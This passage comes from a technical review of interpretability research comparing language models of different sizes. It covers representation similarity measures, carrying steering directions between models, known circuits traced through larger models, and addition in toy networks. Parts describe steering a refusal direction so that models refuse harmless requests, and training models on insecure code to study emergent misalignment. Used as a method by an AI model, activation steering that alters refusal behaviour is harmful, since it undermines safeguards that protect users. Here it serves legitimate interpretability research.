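Model A stores only the first property and model B stores both. Then $X^\top X$ is 4, $Y^\top Y$ has two 4s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and $Y^\top X$ contains a 4 and a 0. The CKA is $16 / (4 \times \sqrt{32})$, or about 0.71. If model C stores only size, its CKA with model A is 0.

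Suppose that model D stores both properties, but its numbers for size are ten times as large as its numbers for the other property. D contains everything that model A does, but their CKA is only 0.01. Its CKA with model C is above 0.99, even though C can't tell an animal from a vehicle. CKA gives the most weight to whatever varies most in the activations, but a model may base an important decision on something that varies very little.

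### Similarity that comes from size alone

CKA also has a statistical bias that matters when comparing small models with large ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that two unrelated sets of activations will usually score above zero, and that this chance score grows with the width of the model divided by the number of inputs. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models require 144 comparisons and two 80-layer models require 6,400, so the deeper pair has many more chances to get a high score by luck.

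To remove both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations for "cat" might be paired with the other model's activations for "truck". They repeat the whole analysis on many shuffled versions, including the search for the best layers, and find the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of them exceed. The corrected score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left( \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0 \right)$$

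For example, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5.

The researchers then repeated a test that Huh and colleagues had used to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They measured the similarity of 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images and their captions. Before the correction, CKA rose steadily with the language model's ability (a correlation of 0.86). After the correction, the correlation was 0.45, and the scores showed no systematic increase with model size.

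A different measure, mutual nearest neighbours, counts how many of each input's ten closest inputs are the same in both models. Chance agreement is about 1% here, whatever the models' width. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models come to agree on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

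*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that this comparison changed two things at once, because nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into a network with the shortest possible total length, then counts the links that two models share. After correction, this overlap also rose with model ability, so agreement isn't confined to close neighbours.

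When the paper also required the lengths of the shared links to match, the trend grew weaker. It gives each link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\lvert \log d_X - \log d_Y \rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and $\tau$ (a different quantity from the threshold above) sets how strict the test is. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at the loosest of the paper's three main settings ($\tau = 1$) and less than 0.0001 at the next ($\tau = 0.01$). Failing that second test is compatible with fairly similar distances.

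The corrected evidence supports some convergence, but a looser kind than the early CKA results suggested. It can't show whether size, data or training is responsible, because the researchers ranked models by ability and all of these vary together. It also comes from comparing language models with image and video models, so it is weak evidence about whether two language models work the same way.

### Language models and untrained networks

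Usama and Chang used CKA to compare language models as they solved 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The main group was 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two models of about 70 billion served as a check. For each model, they found the first layer at which a linear probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly, and treated that layer as the start of the model's decision.

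The average CKA was 0.875 before the decision point and 0.274 after it, and almost every pair of models showed a large drop. Usama and Chang conclude that models process the input in similar ways but compute the answer differently. They expect findings about input processing to carry over to other models, but not findings about reasoning in later layers.

The study's own control casts doubt on the first half of that conclusion. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The random networks also scored higher on mutual nearest neighbours, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. The 0.875 before the decision point is therefore barely higher than the CKA between random networks.

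A likely reason is that random weights don't erase the differences between inputs. Two prompts that share many words will produce similar activations in one untrained transformer and also in another. The shuffling correction can't remove this similarity, because it comes from the shared inputs rather than from chance. A high CKA between trained models is therefore weak evidence that they learned the same thing, unless it clearly exceeds the CKA of untrained networks with the same architectures, measured at the same layers and on the same inputs.

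Despite the lower score after training, the models might still share many useful features that barely affect CKA, like the animal property in model D. The size of the drop after the decision point is also unclear. The main text doesn't state which layers the 0.612 averages over, and it reports a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point.

The models were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), and the gap was about the same when the two largest models were included. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. If models became alike because they had found the right way to represent the world, one would expect them to be more similar on easy problems in every subject.

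Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model, where its predictions were right 66% of the time. When they removed the part of the activations that the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed. That test used just five problems, because it required all 14 models to have answered correctly. With a looser requirement and 224 problems, 5.5% of answers changed.

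They interpret this as information that models encode but hardly use. The probe may also have found little. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, only about three percentage points less often than the probe. Removing what such a weak probe relies on might have little effect even if the models use information about correctness stored elsewhere.

### Moving a working tool between models

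Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) ran a more practical test in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They built a tool inside one model, translated it into another model's activations, and checked whether it still worked. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, giving 110 source-target pairs.

The translation was a ridge map, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The researchers ran the same prompts through both models and fitted the map to predict the target's activations from the source's. They never gave it any labels from the target. They then tried three tools:

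- **A refusal direction**, which is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.
- **A correctness direction**, which they built from 50 questions with known answers and used to choose between possible answers to new questions.
- **A sentiment probe**, which separates positive reviews from negative ones.

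For the first two tools, they measured recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduced:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the result without the tool. For example, if a model refuses 2% of harmless requests without the tool, 82% with its own direction and 42% with the carried one, recovery is (42 − 2)/(82 − 2), or 50%. For sentiment, the table shows accuracy instead, which was 89.5% for the targets' own probes.

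| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Science questions (ARC) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 general questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General questions plus unlabelled task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General questions plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
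| No map (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The refusal results cover 100 of the 110 pairs because one model refused too few requests to be a useful target. A negative value means that answers chosen using the direction were less accurate than those the target chose without it.

The choice of prompts mattered far more than the choice of models. For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the general questions brought recovery to 102%. The prompts also had to resemble the tool's inputs in more than topic. The general set already included 600 ARC questions but recovered only 16% of the ARC effect, because its questions came without answers, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer.

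A difference in size between two models had little effect on how well a refusal direction transferred, once the map between them included the right prompts. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B worked in Llama-3.1-70B with 101% recovery, and the reverse gave 96%. Recovery was the same within model families as between them.

ARC was the exception, since larger sources gave better results. Recovery was at least 86% for every source with 2.6 billion or more parameters, but for the two smallest it ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target. Those two models gained little or nothing on ARC from their own correctness directions. A tool that barely works in a small model is unlikely to work after translation, so small models may be useful sources only for abilities they have.

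### Why the prompts matter

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results by how well the map's training data cover the tool. Suppose that the target's activations are a linear function of the source's, $y = xA + b$, plus some noise. If the tool in the source is the direction $\delta_S$, the matching direction in the target is $\delta_S A$. A ridge map will on average produce a slightly different one:

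$$\delta_S S_\lambda A, \qquad S_\lambda = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

Here $X$ contains the source's activations on the map's training prompts, with the average subtracted, and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. The matrix $S_\lambda$ shrinks directions in which the training data vary little. If $s$ is the sum of the squared activations along a principal direction of the data, the map keeps a fraction $s/(s+\lambda)$ of that direction. With $\lambda = 1$, it keeps 99% of a direction with $s = 99$ but only 1% of a direction with $s = 0.01$. School mathematics problems hardly differ in how harmful they are, so a map trained only on them loses the refusal direction almost completely.

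The coverage score is the length that the tool keeps:

$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta_S S_\lambda \rVert}{\lVert \delta_S \rVert}$$

A coverage score $c$ of 1 means that the data cover the tool fully. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the angle $\theta$ between the average carried tool and the target's own tool satisfies $\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For the refusal direction, the general questions had a coverage of 0.88, so the bound allows an error of up to 28 degrees even when $\kappa = 1$. Adding the task prompts raised coverage to 0.995, which lowers the same bound to 6 degrees.

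The coverage score tracked recovery across more than 16,000 runs. Refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 averaged 99% recovery, and those below 0.8 averaged 4%. Coverage is useful because a researcher can calculate it before trying the tool, without any labels from the target. However, it only indicates whether the prompts are adequate. Among pairs of models tested with the same general questions, coverage didn't predict which pairs would do better.

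Coverage also explains why earlier maps between models failed on new subjects. Armstrong's team fitted maps on prompts from one subject and measured how much of the variation in the target model's activations the maps predicted. On the same subject, the maps explained 48% of it. On other subjects, they did much worse than guessing the average activation every time. A single map trained on all nine subjects did nearly as well on each subject as a map made for that subject.

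### What a carried direction is evidence for

According to Armstrong and colleagues, the refusal result shows that the mechanism corresponds across models. A recovery of 102% supports a narrower claim.

A map fitted on both harmful and harmless requests can learn where the target represents each group. Any source that separates the two groups could then produce something close to the target's own direction, even if the source never refuses anything, and the target's later layers would turn that direction into a refusal. The researchers got 97% recovery with a direction built inside the target from the same 32 requests, without a source model.

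A good control would be a source that can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but has not been trained to refuse the harmful ones. Base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, come close. The study included four base models but used them only for the correctness and sentiment tools.

Carrying those two tools did offer something that the target's unlabelled activations couldn't. With 200 unlabelled ARC questions, the best direction the team could build inside the target had a recovery of −14%, compared with 88% for the carried direction. This is good evidence that the models represent correct answers in corresponding ways, but it doesn't show how either model works out which answer is correct.

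Syed (2026) also used ridge maps in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, but got a much less encouraging result. Syed trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed computed a direction by subtracting the average activation before this training from the average after it. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of answers with code by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random directions of the same length had a much smaller effect in three of the four models, and the result for the fourth was borderline.

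Directions mapped from another model also seemed to work in 6 of 12 cases, with reductions of 13 to 46 answers, but this time random directions or directions at right angles to the real one did about as well. Each control was as long as the direction it was compared with, and the models were the same as before, so the mapped directions were probably longer than the earlier ones. A large enough push in almost any direction may stop a model from adding code to its answers.

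The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Armstrong's team tested whether a direction could cause a specific behaviour, the refusal of harmless requests, which random directions almost never caused. Syed tested whether a direction could stop a behaviour, which is easier to do by accident. Syed also worked at the last layer and fitted the maps on only 115 prompts. Armstrong's team mostly steered refusal from the middle layer, and in their data the maps predicted activations less well at the last layer than in the middle. Nobody has yet tested these differences one at a time.

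Armstrong's results are stronger evidence that directions can carry over between models, because they cover more models and passed the random-direction control. Syed's results show why that control is necessary, since a reduction of 46 answers out of 115 would have looked like a clear success without it.

### Shared information and shared computation

Most of the studies here measure whether models contain the same information. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish this from whether models follow the same steps. Some tools can carry over only between models that share information, but shared information doesn't show which steps the models follow, as in the example of adding 36 and 59.

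Comparing the two models at every layer would help, but different components could still produce similar activations at each layer. To find out whether the models follow the same steps, researchers have to intervene on the intermediate components and see whether both models respond the same way.

Wang and colleagues matched latents between Pythia and Mamba, then traced Mamba's induction circuit, the circuit that continues repeated patterns. Its structure was much the same as in transformers, even though Mamba has no attention heads. One difference was that Mamba often stores information about a token at the next token's position, using a component that mixes neighbouring positions. The correlations between latents had not revealed this difference, and someone who looked for the information at the token's own position could have concluded that Mamba did not store it.

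## Known circuits traced through models of increasing size

Researchers can test whether a large model follows the same steps as a small one by taking a circuit they already understand and looking for it in larger models. They have mostly done this with the induction circuit and the indirect-object circuit, which identifies who received something in a sentence.

### How an induction head works

An attention head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at each token position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions and attends most to the positions whose keys match best. It then copies information from the values at those positions to the current one.

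In the "Mr D urs ley" example, the induction head's key at "urs" encodes that the previous token is "D", and its query at the last "D" matches that key. The information about the previous token comes from a head in a lower layer, so the circuit needs at least two attention layers.

Olsson and colleagues tested this requirement by changing the architecture. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

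$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number and $\sigma$ converts it to a fraction between 0 and 1. The change removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With it, one-layer models learned to use their context much better, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never made, and deeper models made this improvement earlier in training.

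"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning in 34 transformers as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token and its loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. During the same period, the difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and it stayed there in models of many sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th, on a geometric average.

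The timing is good evidence that induction heads form in models of all these sizes, but weaker evidence that they do the same job in each. Olsson and colleagues removed heads only from smaller models and had only about 15 snapshots of training for the large ones. They also point out that something else could have caused both changes, such as the model learning to combine the work of several layers.

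### Previous-token heads in small Pythia models

Trott tracked the simpler half of the induction circuit, the heads that attend to the preceding token, through nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). He called these 1-back heads, and scored each attention head by the share of its attention that goes to the preceding token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first.

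In models of every size, strong 1-back heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. The heads' positions were less predictable. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

Larger models developed 1-back heads slightly earlier, and their highest scores rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Part of this could come from having more heads. Trott tracked the highest-scoring head in each model, and the best of Pythia-410M's 384 heads would tend to score higher than the best of Pythia-70M's 48 even if the heads were otherwise alike. He also measured only where the heads attended, without removing them to test their function.

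### What drives few-shot learning

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as well as small ones. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, focusing on few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives ten examples of a task, such as countries with their capitals, and then a new country whose capital the model must supply.

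They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. Adding that representation to a model can make it perform the task without useful examples. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on proper examples, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

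$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}$ is the average output of head $a$ and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are distinct but related. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% on both induction and function-vector scores. However, function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than about 90% of heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) had similarly found that some important heads in GPT-J behaved like induction heads and others didn't.

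This overlap can make ablation results misleading, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores may also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the induction heads did about as little damage to few-shot accuracy as removing random heads. Removing the function-vector heads did much more damage, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two ablations had similar effects.

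The intuition from small models failed for few-shot learning, although much of the apparent conflict with earlier work comes from the choice of measure. Olsson's measure is the difference in loss between early and late tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, but their advantage shrank as the models grew.

The comparison also favoured function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on few-shot answers but chose induction heads by where they attended in random text. They used separate tasks for choosing heads and for the final test, which prevents overfitting to particular tasks but doesn't remove this advantage. However, the advantage doesn't readily explain why the gap widened with model size.

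Training snapshots of the Pythia models suggest how the two kinds of head are connected. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores that later declined, while no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be an early version of the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another possible explanation is that these heads come to perform several functions, which lowers their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores also hurts performance a lot.

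### The indirect-object circuit

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 Small does it using 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. The main steps are:

1. **Find the repeated name.** At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared.
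2. **Rule it out.** At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read this signal. They change the queries of the heads in the next step so that these attend less to "John".
3. **Copy the other name.** Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and raise its probability.

Induction heads also help with the first step. The previous-token head marks the word after the first "John", and the induction heads use that mark to detect the repetition. Someone who knew only that induction heads copy patterns would not have expected this.

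The team found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced one head's output along one path with its output for a sentence with three unrelated names. A large drop in the model's preference for "Mary" meant that the path mattered. They also tested whether each name-mover head's weights would copy a name the head attended to. The name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

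Removing the name-mover heads revealed another class, backup name-mover heads, which copy the name only when the usual heads are missing. So even a model with about 124 million parameters has this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues also found that zeroing heads gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output. They replaced each head's output with an average instead. Their circuit still failed the hardest tests of whether it included everything the model used.

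### What changed as Pythia models grew

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: identifying indirect objects, matching verbs to subjects, choosing gendered pronouns, and completing a date range with a later year. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

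The heads that performed a given function could change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped after about 30 billion. Late in training, a head in layer 5 stopped predicting the next item in sequences such as days of the week, just as a head in layer 11 got better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable.

To check whether the algorithm stayed the same, the researchers measured how much of the indirect-object computation passed through each expected step. For example, they removed the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name-movers, then divided the resulting damage by the damage from removing everything that could affect the name-movers. After the circuit formed, these scores were stable, generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and above 70% for the heads that produced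 the answer.

This is good evidence that parameter count alone didn't replace the algorithm, because the Pythia models share their data and general design. With a score of 50%, though, the models could also be using other methods alongside the known one. The circuit also varied slightly with size, as it included duplicate-token heads in larger models but not in Pythia-160M. More surprisingly, copy-suppression heads, which make repeated words less likely, worked against the right answer in GPT-2 Small but helped in Pythia by lowering the wrong name's probability.

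Larger models used more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 for pronouns to 0.9 for date ranges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the share of a model's connections in the circuit fell from about 30% in Pythia-70M to about 3% in Pythia-1.4B. The larger model's circuit still has about five or six times as many connections, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Pythia-70M has 54 heads and MLP layers and Pythia-1.4B has 408, which gives the larger model over 50 times as many possible connections.

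All this evidence comes from one model family and from tasks simple enough for small models to solve. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

### The same task in other model families

Results are less consistent across three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the known types of head by where they attended, then removed each group. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion total parameters. The last three columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing each type of head.

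| Model | Accuracy before | Previous-token heads | Name-mover heads | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 58.6% | +26 | −18 | +1 |

Xu concludes that different models rely on different types of head for the task, but the results don't rule out a shared algorithm. Removing the name-mover heads from Pythia 1B may have done no harm because backup heads took over. When Xu removed the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one. The previous-token heads may matter so much because many other computations depend on their output, including those in the induction heads that detect a repeated name.

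Accuracy is also a poor measure for OLMoE. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of prompts, but often ranked another word above both. Removing heads could change how often that happened without affecting the model's choice between the names. Removing the S-inhibition heads barely changed OLMoE's accuracy, but sharply reduced its preference for the right name over the wrong one.

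Xu found that GPT-2 Small preferred the right name only 57% of the time, a baseline result that also needs explaining because Wang's team had measured 99.3% on similar sentences.

Models may look more alike on this task when researchers compare the information passing between components instead of the components themselves. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) covers six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The method finds directions in which a model's activations vary a lot and to which its answer is sensitive. It then checks whether the model can still do the task with only those directions, and whether it fails without them.

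In all six models, the information needed for the indirect-object task passed through small sets of directions at two sites. A linear map from the first set to the second also worked across model families. This is evidence that the models pass on this information in the same way, even if they use different heads. It doesn't identify those heads or show that they follow the same steps within each stage.

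### Circuit analysis in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried these methods on a much larger model, Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), they asked how it answers a multiple-choice question with the letter A, B, C or D. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68%, but the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about what guessing would give, so the researchers had no working circuit from a smaller Chinchilla to use as a guide.

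Three standard methods transferred well. Logit attribution calculates how much each component's contribution to the final vector directly raises the logit of each possible answer. Attention visualization shows where each head attends. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on a question that has a different answer.

Logit attribution identified 32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers that accounted for 80% of the total positive effect on the correct letter. When the team patched all 45 at once, the model mostly gave the answer to the other question. Further tests suggested that some heads bring information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt, and that "correct letter" heads then use that information to attend to the option's label and copy its letter to the output.

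The heads that produced the answer attended directly to the labels. Someone reasoning from induction heads might have wrongly expected the model to attach each label to its answer text and later read the label from there.

The team then tried to work out what information the correct-letter heads used. They could compress the queries and keys into three dimensions without harming the heads' performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions represented an item's place in a list, such as second or third. If that were the whole explanation, the compressed heads should also have worked with other labels.

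With random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Changing the punctuation made little difference. Lieberum and colleagues therefore explained well which components mattered and how they were connected, but only partly what they represented.

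Model size isn't necessarily why simple explanations fail. When Saanum's team tested the usual account of induction heads on more complicated patterns in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they found it incomplete. Simple explanations of smaller models might fail just as often if researchers tested them as widely. The Chinchilla study covered only how the model selects a letter, not how it determines which answer is correct.

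### Whether architecture matters more than size

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Sohan Venkatesh argues that how easily a model's circuits can be isolated depends more on the design of its attention than on its size. He compared three Pythia models, in which each head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which several query heads share one key-value head. For each task, he removed heads in order of importance until the model's performance fell by 80%. The table shows how many he had to remove.

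| Model | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts each model knew | Facts all models in the family knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M couldn't do the induction task, so its induction entry doesn't describe a working circuit. In the other entries, Qwen2.5 always needed fewer removals than Pythia. Size had no consistent effect. Larger Pythia models needed more removals for induction, but the number for shared facts fell and then rose with size.

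Venkatesh also reports a sudden change in how Qwen2.5 recalls facts. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer (layer 0) cut accuracy by 36% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. The most important head was in layer 4 in the smallest model and in layer 0 in the others. The paper's text gives eight as the number of removals for the smallest model, but its table gives one. If the table is right, the circuit changed location without becoming more concentrated. Three model sizes are also too few to show that the change was sudden.

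The main problem with the comparison is that one removal disables a different share of a layer's attention heads in each family. Each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads but only two key-value heads, so removing one key-value head disables six query heads, half of the layer's attention. In Pythia-1.4B, one removal disables one of the layer's 16 heads. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five highest-scoring heads all share one key-value head, as would be expected if removing any of them also removed that key-value head.

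The difference between the two families for induction could disappear if we counted the query heads disabled instead of the number of removals. The six removals in Qwen2.5-1.5B could have disabled as many as 36 query heads, compared with 22 in Pythia-1.4B. A fairer test would remove the same fraction of a layer in both families, or disable one query head at a time in Qwen2.5 while leaving the shared values in place.

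The damage from removing heads in layer 0 may also have little to do with a particular circuit. Every later layer depends on layer 0, so removing half of its attention could disrupt almost any task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most damaging removals for both indirect objects and facts were in layer 0. Venkatesh removed random heads from middle layers as a control and saw no damage, but that doesn't show what removing other layer-0 heads would do. Xu tested random layer-0 heads in OLMo 1B, on a task of continuing ordered sequences. Removing five selected heads from layer 0 cut accuracy by 81 points, but removing five random ones still cut it by 58 points on average.

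General damage could also explain why the Qwen2.5 circuits looked so stable. Venkatesh found the same important heads for easy and hard facts, and suggests that this would help with safety monitoring. But a component that every task needs would be just as stable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in models with up to 4 billion parameters, circuits that were more consistent across examples of one task tended to be less distinct from the circuits for other tasks. Researchers should also measure how much removing a Qwen2.5 circuit harms ordinary text prediction, to find out whether the circuit is specific to recalling facts.

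Removing the top head made the two smaller Qwen2.5 models favour the wrong name in the indirect-object task. This result is harder to explain as general damage, because random output should favour neither name. But a damaged model that simply repeated the most frequent name would also produce the wrong one, which appears twice in the sentence.

Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, and Venkatesh tested factual recall with sentences to complete for Pythia but questions for Qwen2.5. He acknowledges that isolating the effect of attention would take matched models trained with and without shared key-value heads. Without that comparison, the results don't establish that attention design causes the differences between the families, though they do show that researchers shouldn't attribute such differences to size.

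### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

If circuits correspond across sizes, a small model's circuit should help researchers find the large one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to learn this correspondence. They started with a list $s_S$ of how important each attention head and MLP layer is in the small model. A learned matrix $W$ converts the list into scores for the large model's components, and a function $\sigma$ turns these into numbers between 0 and 1:

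$$m = \sigma(s_S W)$$

The method then runs the large model on a prompt with the relevant information changed. For each component $j$, it mixes the activation from the original prompt with the one from the changed prompt:

$$\tilde{A}_j = m_j A_j^{\text{original}} + (1 - m_j) A_j^{\text{changed}}$$

If the scores pick out the right components, this restores the original answer. Training adjusts $W$ to restore that answer, with a penalty for selecting too many components. The researchers have to run the large model many times, but they don't need to know its circuit.

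They tested the method on six tasks. To score a predicted circuit, they kept the top-ranked components, disrupted the rest and measured how much of the model's behaviour survived. They repeated this for circuits of different sizes and combined the results into one score. The table shows the results for multiple-choice questions. "Direct" is the score for a circuit found in the large model itself. An untrained mapping scored 0.25 in most cases, so the last column gives recovery after subtracting the untrained mapping's score, calculated here from the rounded figures.

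| From small to large model | Transferred | Direct | Reported recovery | Recovery above baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

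Recovery was highest from Llama-3 1B to 3B and lower over larger size gaps. The transferred circuit scored about the same in the 3B and 8B models, but recovery was lower in the 8B model because the direct method did more than twice as well there. The 103% recovery in the 3B model therefore partly reflects a weak reference score. The size gap also can't explain Qwen2.5's poor results from 0.5B to 1.5B, since that is a threefold increase, the same as from Llama-3 1B to 3B.

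The small model did provide useful information on several tasks. For Llama-3 1B to 3B, Shao and colleagues trained the mapping $W$ without the task being tested, then scrambled the small model's importance scores as a control. On subtraction, the transferred circuit scored 0.49 with the real scores and 0.25 with the scrambled ones. On indirect objects, one of the best-studied circuits, it scored 0.31 and 0.28. Matching components by their relative depth in the two models did no better than the untrained mapping on any task, so relative depth was not enough to find a component's counterpart in the larger model.

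## How models of different sizes add numbers

Researchers have studied how addition works in one-layer toy transformers, in open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Addition is therefore a good test of whether understanding a toy network helps researchers know what to look for in a much larger one.

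### A toy network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on addition modulo 113. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap round to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these, but only learned to answer the other pairs after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

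The network places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It represents the number by the point's coordinates, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. To add two angles, it uses the standard identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then scores every possible answer $c$:

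$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

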